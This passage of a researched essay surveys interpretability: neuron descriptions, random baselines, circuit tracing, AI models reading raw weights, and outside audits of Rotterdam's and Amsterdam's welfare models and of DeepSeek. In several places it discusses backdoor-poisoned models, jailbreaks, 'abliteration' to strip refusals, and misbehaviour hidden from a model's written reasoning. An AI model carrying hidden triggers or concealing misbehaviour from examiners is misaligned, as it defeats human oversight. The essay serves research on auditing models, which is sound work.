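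The simulation test is more demanding. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong values with values that a model had estimated, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired, so the description captures most of what the neuron contributes when it is strongly active. The remaining 27% could be noise or include some rare use that an examiner would want to know about, and the average doesn't distinguish them.

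In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions do more than summarize the examples the agents had seen, because texts written from a wrong description would probably not have activated the neuron.

None of these results shows that neurons are special, because AI agents may now be good enough to describe almost any quantity inside a language model. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that use random directions, which are mixtures of neurons like the patterns in the earlier table, but with randomly chosen numbers. If agents could describe these just as well, neurons would have no advantage as units of study. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore better evidence for the study's main claim than the 95% or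 the 73%.

### Explanations of untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a reason to insist on such baselines. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to human emotions in the standard analysis, because the researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who checks 1,000 unrelated neurons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 to look meaningful by chance.

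The same thing can happen with neural networks. The paper's main demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones, so the network has learned nothing. When the researchers ran 300 film reviews through it, some of its internal values still correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple classifier could use those values to predict the answer better than chance. The paper acknowledges that the correlations would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Cases are harder when a method finds something well above chance in a trained network but nearly as much in a random one. Other researchers have reported plausible results from random networks for attribution scores, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits.

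Text still has patterns when a network's weights are random, so a neuron in an untrained network may happen to respond strongly to the word "boat". The description "fires on 'boat'" would then be correct and pass a detection test, even though the network would not be using the neuron for anything. This is a serious problem for the 95% figure taken by itself. It is less serious for the 73% figure, because an untrained network predicts text no better than chance, so removing one of its neurons would do no damage for a description to repair.

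The paper also identifies a problem that baselines can't fix. A network may produce the same behaviour in several ways at once, each of which may be enough on its own. Suppose a warning appears if neuron P or neuron Q fires, and both fire. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an examiner who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The 92.2% experiment has a similar ambiguity. It shows that the strongest values are nearly enough to produce the model's predictions, but some of the weak values may be copies that would have produced the same predictions if the strong ones had been missing.

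### What a neuron adds to the output

The closest thing to an independent check of Goodfire's claims came from Anthropic's fellowship programme on 23 November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used different models and looked mainly at how neurons affect the output, whereas most earlier work had looked at what makes them fire. An active neuron always adds the same list of outgoing weights to the network's running total, multiplied by the neuron's current value, so only the size and sign of what it adds can change. A neuron that fires on several unrelated subjects may therefore be making the same contribution each time.

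Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active both when the model has to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases, although hacking and the Bible look unrelated. An earlier automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

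In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's general view and comes from people who do not work for Goodfire, but it does not replicate his 90% figure because they measured something else. A neuron that fires on both hacking and the Gospels would fail a test of coherent inputs but pass theirs. Their measure is more useful for learning what the model is about to write, while learning what it has detected in the text also requires examining the inputs.

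They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text in a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons selected for their apparent meaning did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels people give neurons are therefore good enough for some practical work.

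Other recent research is less favourable to reading single neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that, in several language models, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently responded to others. The concepts tended to occupy mostly separate ranges of the neuron's values, so a value near 2 might indicate one concept and a value near 5 another. This could be compatible with Tigges and colleagues, who found clear meanings mainly at the extremes, but it would make the middle of the range more informative than they suggest. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also start from the view that polysemantic neurons are widespread, and they use several AI agents because a single attempt at a description tends to miss some of a neuron's meanings. Both studies judge neurons by the inputs that activate them, which is where Shone and Dunlap would expect the most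 confusion.

### Unusual texts and unusual combinations

All these percentages come from particular collections of text. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but asked which texts it had used. People want to look inside models partly to predict what they will do in situations nobody has tried. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, odd tokens that make models malfunction, patterns the model has to learn within a single prompt, and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

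The jailbreaks matter most to a supervisor. A neuron could match its description on a billion ordinary sentences and still behave differently on a prompt an attacker wrote to make it do so. The bank's two rules for income records likewise disagreed only on unusual applicants. Goodfire's third test pushed neurons beyond their usual values, but its texts followed the descriptions, so it was unlikely to find inputs the descriptions had missed.

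Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the largest groups in the field, no longer puts most of its effort into a complete account of how networks work. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives priority to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of those problems, so it is not evidence that neurons are unreadable.

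Nanda accepts that researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does, but worries that they could not guarantee that they had found everything. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An examiner could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan, because it would depend on what later neurons do when both are active.

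## From readable neurons to an understood prediction

Suppose an examiner has a correct label for every neuron in a language model. To explain why the model wrote one word instead of another, she also needs to know which neurons affected that choice and how their effects combined. If ten neurons determined each word, she could work out their combined effect by hand, but the real number is much larger.

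### Neurons per token

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons that 23 open models need at each token. The name is a pseudonym, and the study, which appeared on a forum on 28 November, has had no peer review. It builds on the experiment in which Tigges and colleagues kept only a model's strongest neuron values and saw its loss rise by 2.9%. inneratom-ai fixed the rise at 2.9% for every model and measured how many neurons each one had to keep.

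Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many. The number needed also rose with model size in the three other families of dense models, which use the whole network for every token.

| Family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
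|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

At five seconds each, reading 286,000 labels would take about 397 hours, and the examiner would then have read the labels for one token.

The post also revises the figure from Tigges and colleagues, who had left intact one expert (subnetwork) that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough.

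In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons look selective partly because of the router, the component that assigns tokens to experts. A neuron that receives only similar tokens has little chance to respond to anything else. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model Tigges and colleagues studied, and warns that the result may differ there.

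Part of the rise with size may come from the test. The larger models start with a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount, which makes the test stricter for them.

The counts also include more neurons than most examiners would need to consider, because they cover every neuron that helps keep the predictions intact, even those that would have done the same whichever answer the model gave. An examiner who wants to know why a model wrote "Austin" instead of "Sacramento" can ignore neurons that only make a city name likely.

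### Tracing one answer

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for questions of this kind in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.). The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the parts of a network influenced one another on a single prompt. One example prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin".

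The researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to use, so they first built a *replacement model* by training a second network to reproduce the output of the neuron layers using features that are easier to label. On its own, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, so for each prompt they added *error terms*, the exact differences between the original's values and the replacement's. With these included, the replacement model gives the original's answer exactly, but nobody can say what an error term means.

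They then turned the calculation for this one prompt into a weighted sum, so that each feature's influence on another became a single number. In the exclusive-or network, for example, when both agencies have confirmed the address, x1 contributes +1 through neuron A and −2 through neuron B, for a total of −1. When the second agency has not confirmed it, x1 contributes only the +1. Each total is correct only for its own case, so an attribution graph explains one prompt and may not hold for the next. The graph also treats which earlier words the model attended to as given, and does not explain why it attended to them.

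The resulting graph was still far too large to read. The researchers *pruned* it by deleting the features and connections that had little influence on the answer. They reported that pruning typically removed nine tenths of the features, while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. Finally, they *grouped* related features by hand, so that several features about Texas became one box labelled "Texas".

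In the finished diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together make "Austin" more likely. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", as if the model were using a memorised association alongside the two-step reasoning. To test the diagram, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, and the model then output "Sacramento".

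testingthewaters suggests asking of any explanation whether it tells you more about the model's behaviour than simply reading the prompt would. Anyone who reads the Dallas prompt expects "Austin", so an explanation that predicts "Austin" has achieved little. The swap to "Sacramento" is better evidence, because nobody could have predicted it without knowing where the model represents the state.

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They were judging their own results on prompts they had chosen, so a supervisor examining a prompt from a real complaint might succeed less often.

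### Circuits made of neurons

Using neurons instead of learned features would avoid the error terms that come from an imperfect copy. The research organisation Transluce tried this in November 2025. The conference version of its work, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mainly concerns grammar. A model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like", and the reverse after "The athletes that the managers like". The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that accounts for this preference.

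They scored every neuron for its contribution, kept those with the highest scores as the circuit, and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the strength of the preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose the whole model prefers "does" by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8, and the preference with every neuron at its average is 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95. A second measure, *completeness*, uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that it is enough by itself and that nothing else can do its job.

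About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, although the model has about 459,000 at every token. Earlier studies had found much larger circuits, partly because they measured the output of a whole layer, where each number mixes contributions from thousands of neurons. Measuring each neuron before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better scoring method reduced them further. This method uses a simplified version of the model, but Arora and colleagues tested the finished circuits on the original, so flaws in the simplification cannot have inflated the result.

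They also repeated Anthropic's experiment with cities, states and capitals on a version of Llama. Small groups of neurons carried out the step from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer. The two-step reasoning therefore also occurs outside Claude, and it can be found without Anthropic's learned features.

The count of 200 neurons is consistent with the earlier count of hundreds of thousands because it covers a narrower task. Setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to account for whether the verb is singular or plural. The circuit also covers only four sentence patterns, and the researchers tested each pattern on 40 new pairs of sentences.

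*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduced a grammatical behaviour in the model pythia-1b to an even smaller circuit of 18 neurons and some attention heads, the components that move information between words. Two versions of the scoring method placed all 18 neurons among their top 35. They agreed on 42 of the top 50, but only 356 of the top 1,024. The two versions seem to identify the same most important neurons but give different lists for the rest of the explanation.

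### When a small circuit misleads

Another approach is to train models to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits they found were often easy to interpret, but for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the model less capable. In a post about the work, the researchers say such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and they think anyone is unlikely to ever train a frontier model this way. They hope to produce a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020.

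A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives several kinds of evidence that the pruning in that study can produce circuits that don't reflect how the model works. It warns against aiming only for the smallest circuit that performs a task well.

The bank's two income records show how this can happen. The rule was 3 × x1 − 2 × x2, where x1 is the income on the application form and x2 the income on the tax return. Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 30, and the average income is 30. An analyst who keeps x1 and sets x2 to its average gets a smaller rule, 3 × x1 − 60. Both rules make the same decision for every applicant whose documents match, so the analyst might conclude that the bank ignores tax returns. But the self-employed applicant with 30 on the form and 40 on the return scores 30 under the smaller rule and 10 under the full one. The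 smaller rule would approve her loan, but the bank refuses it because of the income on her tax return.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Testing a circuit on more examples might have exposed that mistake, but only if the examples included someone like her. A mathematical proof covers every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed using the length of such a proof to measure how well someone understands a model.

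"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves how accurate it is and requires no understanding of how it works. Someone who knows that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output can take a shortcut. Roughly speaking, they can check that attention favours the larger number in each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs, check that the copying works, and calculate how much the remaining numbers could interfere.

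A proof can also be short because it guarantees very little, so the measure includes both the proof's length and how close its guaranteed accuracy is to the model's real accuracy. Across 151 trained models, shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave guarantees closer to the real accuracy.

The shortcuts still guaranteed less than the models achieved, mainly because of small errors with no pattern. If 100 random errors of 0.01 affect an output, they mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.1. A short proof can't cover each error separately, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances accumulate until the guarantee is useless.

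In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same test to published explanations of small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The explanations in earlier papers gave no useful guarantee of accuracy, while their own more detailed one guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The test can therefore show that a convincing explanation is incomplete. But it requires a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for a task like picking the largest number but not for giving good advice.

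### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that this line of research is probably hopeless for advanced models. The weights of such a model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that much compression were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

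Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that shortening the explanation to its main patterns loses the edge cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these cases, which no simple rule gets right, and the risks often lie there. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule.

Critics also point to poor past results. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts worked less well. The objection that this takes too much labour is already out of date, since the scoring method of Arora and colleagues needs only one backward pass through the network for each example. It is harder to dismiss the problem with format, because a circuit that works on four sentence patterns may also fail on a fifth.

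One reply is that a supervisor rarely needs an explanation of the whole model. Under Lazar's definition, what counts as an explanation depends on what the audience wants to know, and a particular question can have a short answer even when the model has no short description. For example, 200 neurons account for a language model's choice between "does" and "do", though the whole model may be incompressible.

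The essay partly accepts this and recommends *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a general property such as honesty. An examiner could use such a pattern to test whether a model is being honest without understanding everything else the model does. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he is not neutral between it and its rivals.

The reply works for questions about particular predictions but is much weaker for guarantees, which depend on every edge case a summary leaves out. A supervisor also has to think of the right question. Nobody would have checked how the hospital's pneumonia model used asthma without a reason to suspect a problem.

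### AI systems as readers

If people can't read enough, a machine might read for them. Researchers already delegate part of the work. In parameter decomposition, Goodfire explains, a separately trained network predicts which pieces of the weights matter for each prompt. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made the more ambitious claim that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could read the raw weights of small networks and identify what each had learned to do. They reported that it could also repair networks and write new ones. They called this *weight-space programming*.

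AI models can identify which game a network plays from its weights, at least for simple video games. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four such networks three times each. Both models named the right game every time. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both did no better than chance, so they must have been using the weights and not just guessing from the size of the network.

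In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) replied that a skilled human researcher could do the same. Each weight in the first layer connects to a known square of the game board, and the prompt labels what each input stands for, such as the player or a moving object. He used three lines of code to combine the weights for each square and draw the results as a heatmap. In Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to hit a ball, the player's squares form a line along the bottom. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible. One commenter disagreed that the pictures were so obvious, but anyone can check by drawing the heatmaps.

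Goworek and colleagues reached a similar view after training networks on three games they had invented. Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did, and it often named a familiar game that didn't fit. The first layer is the easiest to read because people have already labelled its inputs, whereas the weights in later layers connect quantities that have no labels.

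Familiar answers were an even larger problem in image networks. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 networks of about 125,000 weights without saying what the pictures showed. Claude recognised a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of vehicle and animal pictures, and correctly found which outputs belonged together. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude found the group in its new place but named the classes in the standard order, so every name in the group was wrong. It also mistook a satellite-image network with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. Ahmed ran most tests once and did not test Astra, so these results do not refute the MIT report.

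Astra's most impressive repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report, 93% of Qwen's answers had repeated themselves until they ran out of room, and the edit reduced that to 33.1%. The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, whose mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that an edit could remove. Astra could run code and observe Qwen's answers. Goedecke says Astra compared texts that looped with texts that didn't, found the weights responsible, and trimmed them until the looping stopped, as a competent researcher would have done.

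A successful repair is weak evidence of understanding, because a system that tries enough changes will eventually find one that helps. Marasini and colleagues therefore limited how many weights an AI system could edit and how much computing it could use. They describe the ability to make such repairs as still at an early stage.

### Checking the reader

Goworek and colleagues obtained one explanation that a person can check thoroughly. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, and two AI systems separately translated its weights into ordinary Python code without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. If those states were a random sample, the programs would almost certainly disagree with the network in fewer than one state in 16,000. A programmer can also read the code to see how the network plays. The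 network ignores the bricks and uses two neurons to track the ball's direction and four to predict where it will land. The next layer then moves the paddle there.

But Astra had built this network from a plan. It used only 815 of the 20,486 available weights, whereas ordinary training sets nearly all of them. For many tasks there may be no such plan to recover. When the researchers asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, its attempts averaged about 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. The readable network is therefore not evidence that trained networks have equally good explanations.

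A reader's answers need checking, however confident the reader is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another language model, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight game networks whose weights had been randomly shuffled, with a median confidence of 80%. An examiner can test for this by mixing shuffled files and files with rearranged outputs in with the real ones, as Goworek's team and Ahmed did. If the reader gives the same answer after the evidence for it is removed, the answer came from somewhere else. The examiner can also use ordinary software to look up every weight the reader quotes.

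For a language model, she could ask the reader to predict the effect of a change, such as replacing Texas with California, before anyone makes it. The prediction has to be specific enough that the result could prove it wrong. If the reader produced 100,000 lines of code instead, she would have a second large model to understand, even if the code matched the first one perfectly.

Hidden faults are the hardest case. Goworek's team gave Astra the weights of small language models and asked which one had been poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. In all ten runs Astra identified a model poisoned during its original training, and in seven of ten it identified one poisoned afterwards. But it never found the trigger or described the misbehaviour, so a supervisor would have no way to confirm its answer.

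If a reader named a trigger, she could type it in and see what happened, but she couldn't check a report of no trigger that way. She could test the reader on models in which she had planted triggers, but even if it found all 50, it might still miss about 6% of similar ones. An attacker would also try to hide his trigger in a way she hadn't thought of.

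## What outsiders found when they were given the whole model

Journalists, government testers and researchers have received complete models that other people built. They could read, run and alter these models, and also *probe* them, which means recording the values inside a model while it runs. If the argument is right, outsiders who only read a model will learn little about why it makes its predictions, but they might still learn from experiments.

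### Rotterdam's 500 trees

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years obtaining the version from 2020 and 2021. Rotterdam handed over the source code, a list of variables, its performance reports and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data, but it sent a web file with charts of each variable, and the code behind the charts turned out to contain the records of 12,707 people. The journalists contacted dozens of other cities, and none gave them as much.

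The model takes 315 input variables and passes them through 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests and outputs a number. The model adds up the 500 numbers and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. People in the top tenth were likely to be investigated.

A single tree is easy to follow, and *rotterdam risk scores*, an online reconstruction of the calculator, shows one. The 500 trees together contain at most 4,500 questions. At five seconds each, a person could read them all in just over six hours, so the length of the file is not the main obstacle.

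The model is hard to follow because each answer determines which questions come next. In a simplified tree in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a woman gets questions about her relationship, children and living situation, while a man gets entirely different ones. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's. To find out how gender affects a particular person's score, a reader would have to follow that person through all 500 trees twice, once as a man and once as a woman, which would take much longer than running the model.

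Outsiders did find some serious faults by reading. The model used 54 variables based on caseworkers' subjective judgments. It recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise for someone's motivation had the same effect as criticism of it. About half the people had a 0 for native language, and the city could not say what the 0 meant. The source code included a test for bias that Rotterdam said it had never run, although it had run similar ones. The outsiders learned all of this without working out what the trees did, because they could rely on code, documents and the city's answers to questions, which people had written for other people to understand.

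The city's own evaluation ranked age as the most important variable, with nearly three times the impact of the next one. This ranking does not show whether being young raises or lowers a score, a limitation it shares with the importance chart that confused people in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues.

To find the direction of an effect, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training records and changed one thing at a time. In one copy everyone was listed as a man, and in another everyone was listed as a woman. The model flagged the women 1.25 times as often as the men. It also gave them scores almost 0.02 higher on average, compared with a gap of 0.01 between women and men in the original data. Other differences between the sexes must have hidden part of the effect of gender.

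Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents in the real data were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists changed everyone's data to show one child, the factor was only 1.09. Much of the gap therefore came from other traits that are more common among parents, such as having been in a relationship.

For these experiments, the journalists had to study the source code and the data to learn which variables must change together. A person can't be a parent with no children, for example. The journalists found more than 130 dependencies of this kind.

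### Inventing a single mother

The journalists also invented people, starting with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare. He ranked 16,815th of 30,000, and anyone ranked above 27,000 was at risk of investigation. They then changed him step by step into "Sara", a single mother who is short of money.

| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
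| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

Trouble paying bills moves Sara up the fewest places, but it takes her over the cutoff. On its own, it might have left the original man far below the cutoff.

The ranks are approximate because the city did not release everybody's scores. Lighthouse Reports instead drew 30,000 random scores from a bell curve with the mean and spread the city supplied. Scores on a bell curve are crowded in the middle, so a small rise there moves someone past more people than the same rise near the top. The number of places someone appears to move with each change therefore depends on the order of the changes, and the table can't show which characteristic matters most.

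The evidence for interactions is also mixed. Lighthouse Reports describes the model as highly non-linear, meaning that the same change can affect two people very differently. But being a woman added an average of 0.022 to the scores of people without children and 0.018 to those of parents, so gender and parenthood hardly interact on average. The effect could still vary a lot between individuals, because opposite effects cancel out when averaged, as they did in the exclusive-or network.

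Nobody could have tested every combination of 315 variables. The journalists built their profiles from the variables that had raised scores individually and from interviews with people the city had investigated. If an unusual combination raised scores but nobody had mentioned it to them, they would probably have missed it. Some of the altered profiles also described people who were unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones and got mostly similar results.

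The journalists could not answer two of the most important questions from the model alone. The first was whether its dependence on age had any basis. They learned from the leaked records and public statistics that the training data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched the welfare population. The second was whether the groups that the model flagged really broke the rules more often. Rotterdam would not release the results of its investigations, so the journalists could show whom the model flagged but not whether it was wrong more often about women than about men.

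Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own testing had led to similar conclusions. The city had owned the model for years, but it too seems to have found the bias by testing.

### Amsterdam's fifteen variables

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for closer investigation. It used only 15 variables, including an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. Smart Check was an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the values, sometimes with extra terms for chosen pairs of variables. A reader can plot a curve to see, for example, how much each additional address adds to the score. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city gave several versions of the model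 to journalists, who built a hypothetical applicant and used the models to see how Smart Check would score that person.

Even a perfect reading of those curves would not have revealed the model's main fault, which was bias. Nationality and gender were not among the 15 variables, so no curve showed their effect. The method from Rotterdam would not have worked either, because there was no gender entry to switch from male to female. The bias arose because the variables the model did use were distributed differently across groups of applicants. Finding it required data about real applicants, including their nationality and whether an investigation had been justified.

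European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran itself, returning only totals. The first version of the model produced these results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

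Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among the people it flagged, the model was more often wrong about those who were Dutch. The model can therefore look biased against either group, depending on the measure. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The city then weighted past cases differently depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and retrained the model. On applications from 2021 and 2022, this nearly removed the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, reported that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at finding applications worth investigating.

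In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications, and neither claim proved true. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city ended the project that November.

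Part of the failure is easy to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, but caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people, so Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low. The city could have corrected that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or staff may have judged them differently, since the city admitted that "worth investigating" was a subjective label. Chance may also have contributed, because among 1,600 applications, fairly few people in each group were wrongly flagged.

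Openness did help, though only after the pilot. The journalists confirmed the city's figures on nationality and found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city's documents did not mention. Correcting for nationality had widened that gap. The journalists still had to trust the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran the tests.

Smart Check was not a high-dimensional model, so it is poor evidence that such models resist understanding. It does show that a supervisor needs some information the model doesn't contain. A curve can show exactly how an extra address affects a score, but not who will apply next summer or how many addresses they will have.

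### Running DeepSeek on government servers

Language models have no readable curves, but anyone can download many of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several of them. For its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model on rented cloud hardware instead of using DeepSeek's own service, and tested it on nine sets of tasks in programming, cybersecurity, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning.

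DeepSeek's published results suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at about eight months. The difference depended heavily on the choice of test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| PortBench (CAISI's unpublished programming tasks) | 44% | 60% |
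| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public reasoning puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly. It had also chosen its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. These precautions make the eight-month figure more credible, though it still depends on which tests CAISI thinks are important.

CAISI had every weight, but all the findings it reports came from the model's answers, not from inspecting the weights. Having the weights let CAISI choose the settings, be sure which model it was testing, and test that model apart from the software around it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises an evaluation in which three earlier DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models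 did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that the testers ran the weights locally. A filter on DeepSeek's website therefore cannot explain the result. The tendency must be in the weights, but the test does not show which weights produce it or whether anybody intended it.

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, published the earlier evaluation with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates", so neither body is disinterested. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, which offers some protection against bias, but outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests.

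Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them so that it stops refusing harmful requests, a procedure called *abliteration*. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model with public weights, CAISI says it did not test any version altered in this way. It describes its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse the model. In the refusal tests, the American models also had their companies' additional filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The tests therefore give a reasonable comparison of what users encounter, but not of the weights themselves.

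### A hidden objective and four teams

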